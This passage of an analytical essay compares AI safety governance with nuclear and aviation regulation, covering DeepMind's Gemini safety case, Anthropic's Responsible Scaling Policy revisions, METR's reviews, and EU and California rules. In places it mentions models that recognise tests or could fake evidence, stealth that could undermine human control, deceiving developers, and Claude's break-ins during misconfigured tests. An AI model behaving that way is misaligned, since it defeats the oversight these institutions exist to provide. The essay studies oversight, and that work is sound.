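Most of the work in the first two rows is careful writing. A better main claim might have been that one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, used by named teams with a listed set of tools for four months, would not cause losses above $1 billion by covertly pursuing its own aims. Reviewers could then have looked for a counter-example without first having to decide what the claim meant.

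The problem in the last row is a failure of transfer. Nuclear and aviation engineers can assume that a component is not trying to influence their opinion of it, and safety cases inherited that assumption. Developers cannot rely on it for a frontier model, however well they draft the safety case. They would need evidence that the model cannot easily fake, perhaps from its internal activity.

Less of DeepMind's argument also works for newer models. The argument needs only one of the two abilities to be missing, which gave the company some protection against a mistake about the other. A developer whose model often recognises tests would struggle to claim that it lacks basic situational awareness, so the whole case would then depend on showing that the model is bad at hiding things.

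## Who decides that a system is safe enough

DeepMind published its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, and outside reviewers published their objections eleven months later. The company did not have to answer them, and it had not needed anyone's approval to release the model. In Britain, by contrast, the Office for Nuclear Regulation can refuse to let a nuclear operator start a reactor until the regulator is satisfied with the safety case.

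### Regulators, assessors and incident reports

Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator certifies it, and the regulator can later withdraw its approval. The FAA certified the 737 MAX after leaving most of the checking to Boeing. After the second crash, it grounded the fleet for 20 months, until Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors. The FAA's power to ground aircraft was useful even after it had made a serious mistake.

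Safety-critical industries also use assessors who did not design the system, but independence alone is not enough. QinetiQ, for example, signed off the Nimrod work without reading BAE's reports.

Companies in these industries must also report failures, including some that hurt nobody. In the United States, an aircraft operator must notify the NTSB immediately if the flight controls malfunction, even if the aircraft lands safely. Incomplete reports, such as the Lion Air captain's, are less useful.

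The public needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive published one in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggested an upper limit of about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death at work each year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, who have not chosen the risk. Regulators usually require no further reduction once the risk is below about 1 in a million a year. Between that level and the upper limit, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

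### What is reasonably practicable

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 case about a miner killed when an unsupported part of a roadway collapsed. An employer may decline a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so a precaution can be required even when its cost somewhat outweighs that risk.

Suppose a factory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a fire that would kill ten workers, and it will run for 30 years. The expected number of deaths is

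10 × 1/10,000 × 30 = 0.03

If preventing one death is worth £2 million, which is close to the figure the British government uses, preventing this fire is worth £60,000. A £100,000 sprinkler system that would prevent it costs 1.7 times the benefit, but the owner would still have to install it. The law sets no exact ratio, but the owner could probably refuse a system that cost £5 million, more than 80 times the benefit.

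This comparison stops working when the possible harm has no clear limit. Suppose a safeguard would lower the probability of AI killing all eight billion people by one in a million. That would save 8,000 expected lives, worth £16 billion. If the reduction is only one in a billion, the safeguard is worth £16 million. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so two people could differ a thousandfold about what a company should spend. If they also count everyone who would have been born later, almost no cost is disproportionate, and the company can never stop adding precautions.

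A fixed limit avoids some of this, but it is demanding. Greenblatt considered a standard of a 0.25 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed everyone and the risk fell within one year, each person would face a 1 in 400 chance of death, 25 times the British limit for the public. If the risk were spread over four years, the annual chance would still be about six times the limit.

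British companies often avoid the calculation by showing that they follow established good practice. AI developers have little established practice to follow, so they have mostly written their own rules.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund read this as an implied promise to pause if those measures were not ready. The promise always had an exception, which in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones.

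Anthropic also set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for a model that could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", similar to a safety case, identifying the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. It said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omits the affirmative case and the promise to keep risk below acceptable levels.

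One of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement of version 3.0 was that nobody could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

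Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some safeguards were beyond any single company. The RAND Corporation had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic's broadest argument is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

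Williams and Freund report that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Ambiguous evidence is a real difficulty, but in a nuclear safety case it counts against the operator, who has to show that the plant is safe. Anthropic had earlier applied the same principle when it introduced stronger safeguards without being sure that its models needed them. The argument about competition is stronger, but it mainly supports having a regulator. Boeing does not have to worry that a rival will skip certification, because the FAA applies the same rules to both.

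### What replaced the promise

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. At the higher thresholds, it recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not lead to catastrophe. Anthropic requires itself to make such an argument only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

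The main new document is the Risk Report, due every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each report to cover how a model could cause catastrophe, the evidence about its abilities, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. If the decision depends heavily on other companies' models being risky too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

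Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They became more positive as they studied it. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and the Risk Reports also cover some models used only inside the company. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework".

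Later versions addressed part of that complaint. Version 3.2, in April, let the trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in July, required Anthropic to disclose each time it redacts something from a public report. Version 3.4 also guaranteed the unredacted report to fewer people, at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff. It was still the current version on 2 December 2026.

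### A threshold that is hard to recognise

Anthropic also replaced its research thresholds. The new one applies if AI could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if automating research doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If progress without AI's help would multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

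METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about this risk twice. In May, METR (2026) found that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. One problem was that the report relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and questions. In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

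Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR calculated that the figures in the private August report implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. METR may not have prompted the announcement, since Anthropic had already warned investors that it might meet the threshold soon.

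The consequences are less clear than they would be in aviation. Anthropic must get a full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold. But the day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have crossed it. The company decides both when the rule takes effect and which model it applies to.

Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models, though no rule required it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This counts against the fear that dropping the promise would make a pause unthinkable, although Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes.

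### Google's internal approval

Google still requires safety cases. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level needs one before public release and, if the level concerns AI research, before high-risk use inside the company. An internal body, which Google calls "the appropriate governance function", decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google involves outsiders where it considers this appropriate or the law requires it.

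Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. A model reaches one of these levels when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google will then assess the remaining risk periodically, but it does not require a safety case at that level. A model could therefore gain the abilities that DeepMind argued Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked, and Google would still not require a new safety case.

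Google has kept more of the engineers' document and Anthropic has done more to let outsiders see its reasoning, but neither gives an outsider the final decision.

### Outsiders inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Amodei had compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can redact the evidence for them.

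In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that important evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

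A month before the announcement, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do a bank supervisor's job. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges is right about authority, because a bank supervisor's power comes from law, but METR's access can still be useful. METR has gone further than QinetiQ did for the Nimrod by publicly criticising one of Anthropic's reports and disagreeing with part of another.

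OpenAI also lets outsiders test early versions of its models before release, and reports that it has done so since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of risks including scheming, deception and offensive cybersecurity. The testers use their own methods, and their results supplement the company's evaluations.

The White House has also asked for outside checks. In September, AI companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, a signatory, says they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

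### Europe and California

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, a company that signs must state in advance what level of risk it will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The company must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. It does not have to wait for approval. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing.

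California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and describe any role outside evaluators played, though they don't have to use outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no power to approve models.

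Both sets of rules require companies to report incidents. The European deadlines range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but its definition of an incident mostly covers events that have already caused death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Claude's break-ins during misconfigured tests injured nobody, so a company could plausibly argue that it need not report them. An aircraft operator must report a flight-control failure even if everyone survives.

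The arrangements differ most in who chooses the assessor and whether anyone can stop a release:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | What the assessor sees | What the assessor can publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear licensing | The law names the regulator | Whatever the regulator requires | Its decisions and reasons, minus sensitive details | The regulator |
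| Review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | The full report, apart from legally necessary redactions | Its findings, minus confidential information | Anthropic |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Its conclusions, with evidence that Anthropic may redact | Anthropic |
| Google's framework | Google | Its internal body sees the safety case | Google decides | Google's internal body |
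| White House accord | The company | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | The company |
| EU Code of Practice | The company | Enough of the model to test it | The company publishes a summary where necessary | The company, or the Commission under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | The company, if it uses one | The company decides | The company summarises the results | The company |

### Whether approval can come before the science

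Independent approval may be the largest part of safety engineering that AI has not adopted. Researchers have copied hazard analysis, stress testing and safety cases, but a company can ignore the results. Anthropic largely agrees, writing in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training.

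The main objection to requiring a regulator's approval is that nobody yet knows what the regulator should approve. METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same evidence about research automation, and both remained very uncertain how to interpret it. A regulator would have had to guess as well. Rules written too early can also fix the wrong test in law. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later it decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not require them. A law based on the first version would have required expensive safeguards that Anthropic no longer thought necessary.

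The US government began certifying aircraft in 1927, before the science of aircraft safety was mature. System safety and the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours came decades later. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know by investigating accidents. AI regulators cannot learn about the worst catastrophes that way, so reports of near misses matter more to them.

The objection is therefore strong against a numerical standard for certifying a frontier model, but weaker against the other institutions. An investigator can find out why a model had internet access during a test without a theory of alignment. A regulator that can delay a release also needs less scientific knowledge than one that must certify a model as safe. It can ask the developer for a safety argument and withhold permission until it gets a good one, as British nuclear inspectors do.

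A regulator would still need inspectors who can recognise a bad safety argument. Inspectors who can't will either block everything or, like the FAA with the 737 MAX, hand the work back to the company. Few people outside the AI companies have the necessary experience, and the companies can pay them more than a government can. METR's work inside Anthropic is valuable partly because it gives some outsiders that experience. A regulator could hire them and give them the access they have now, along with the power to refuse approval.
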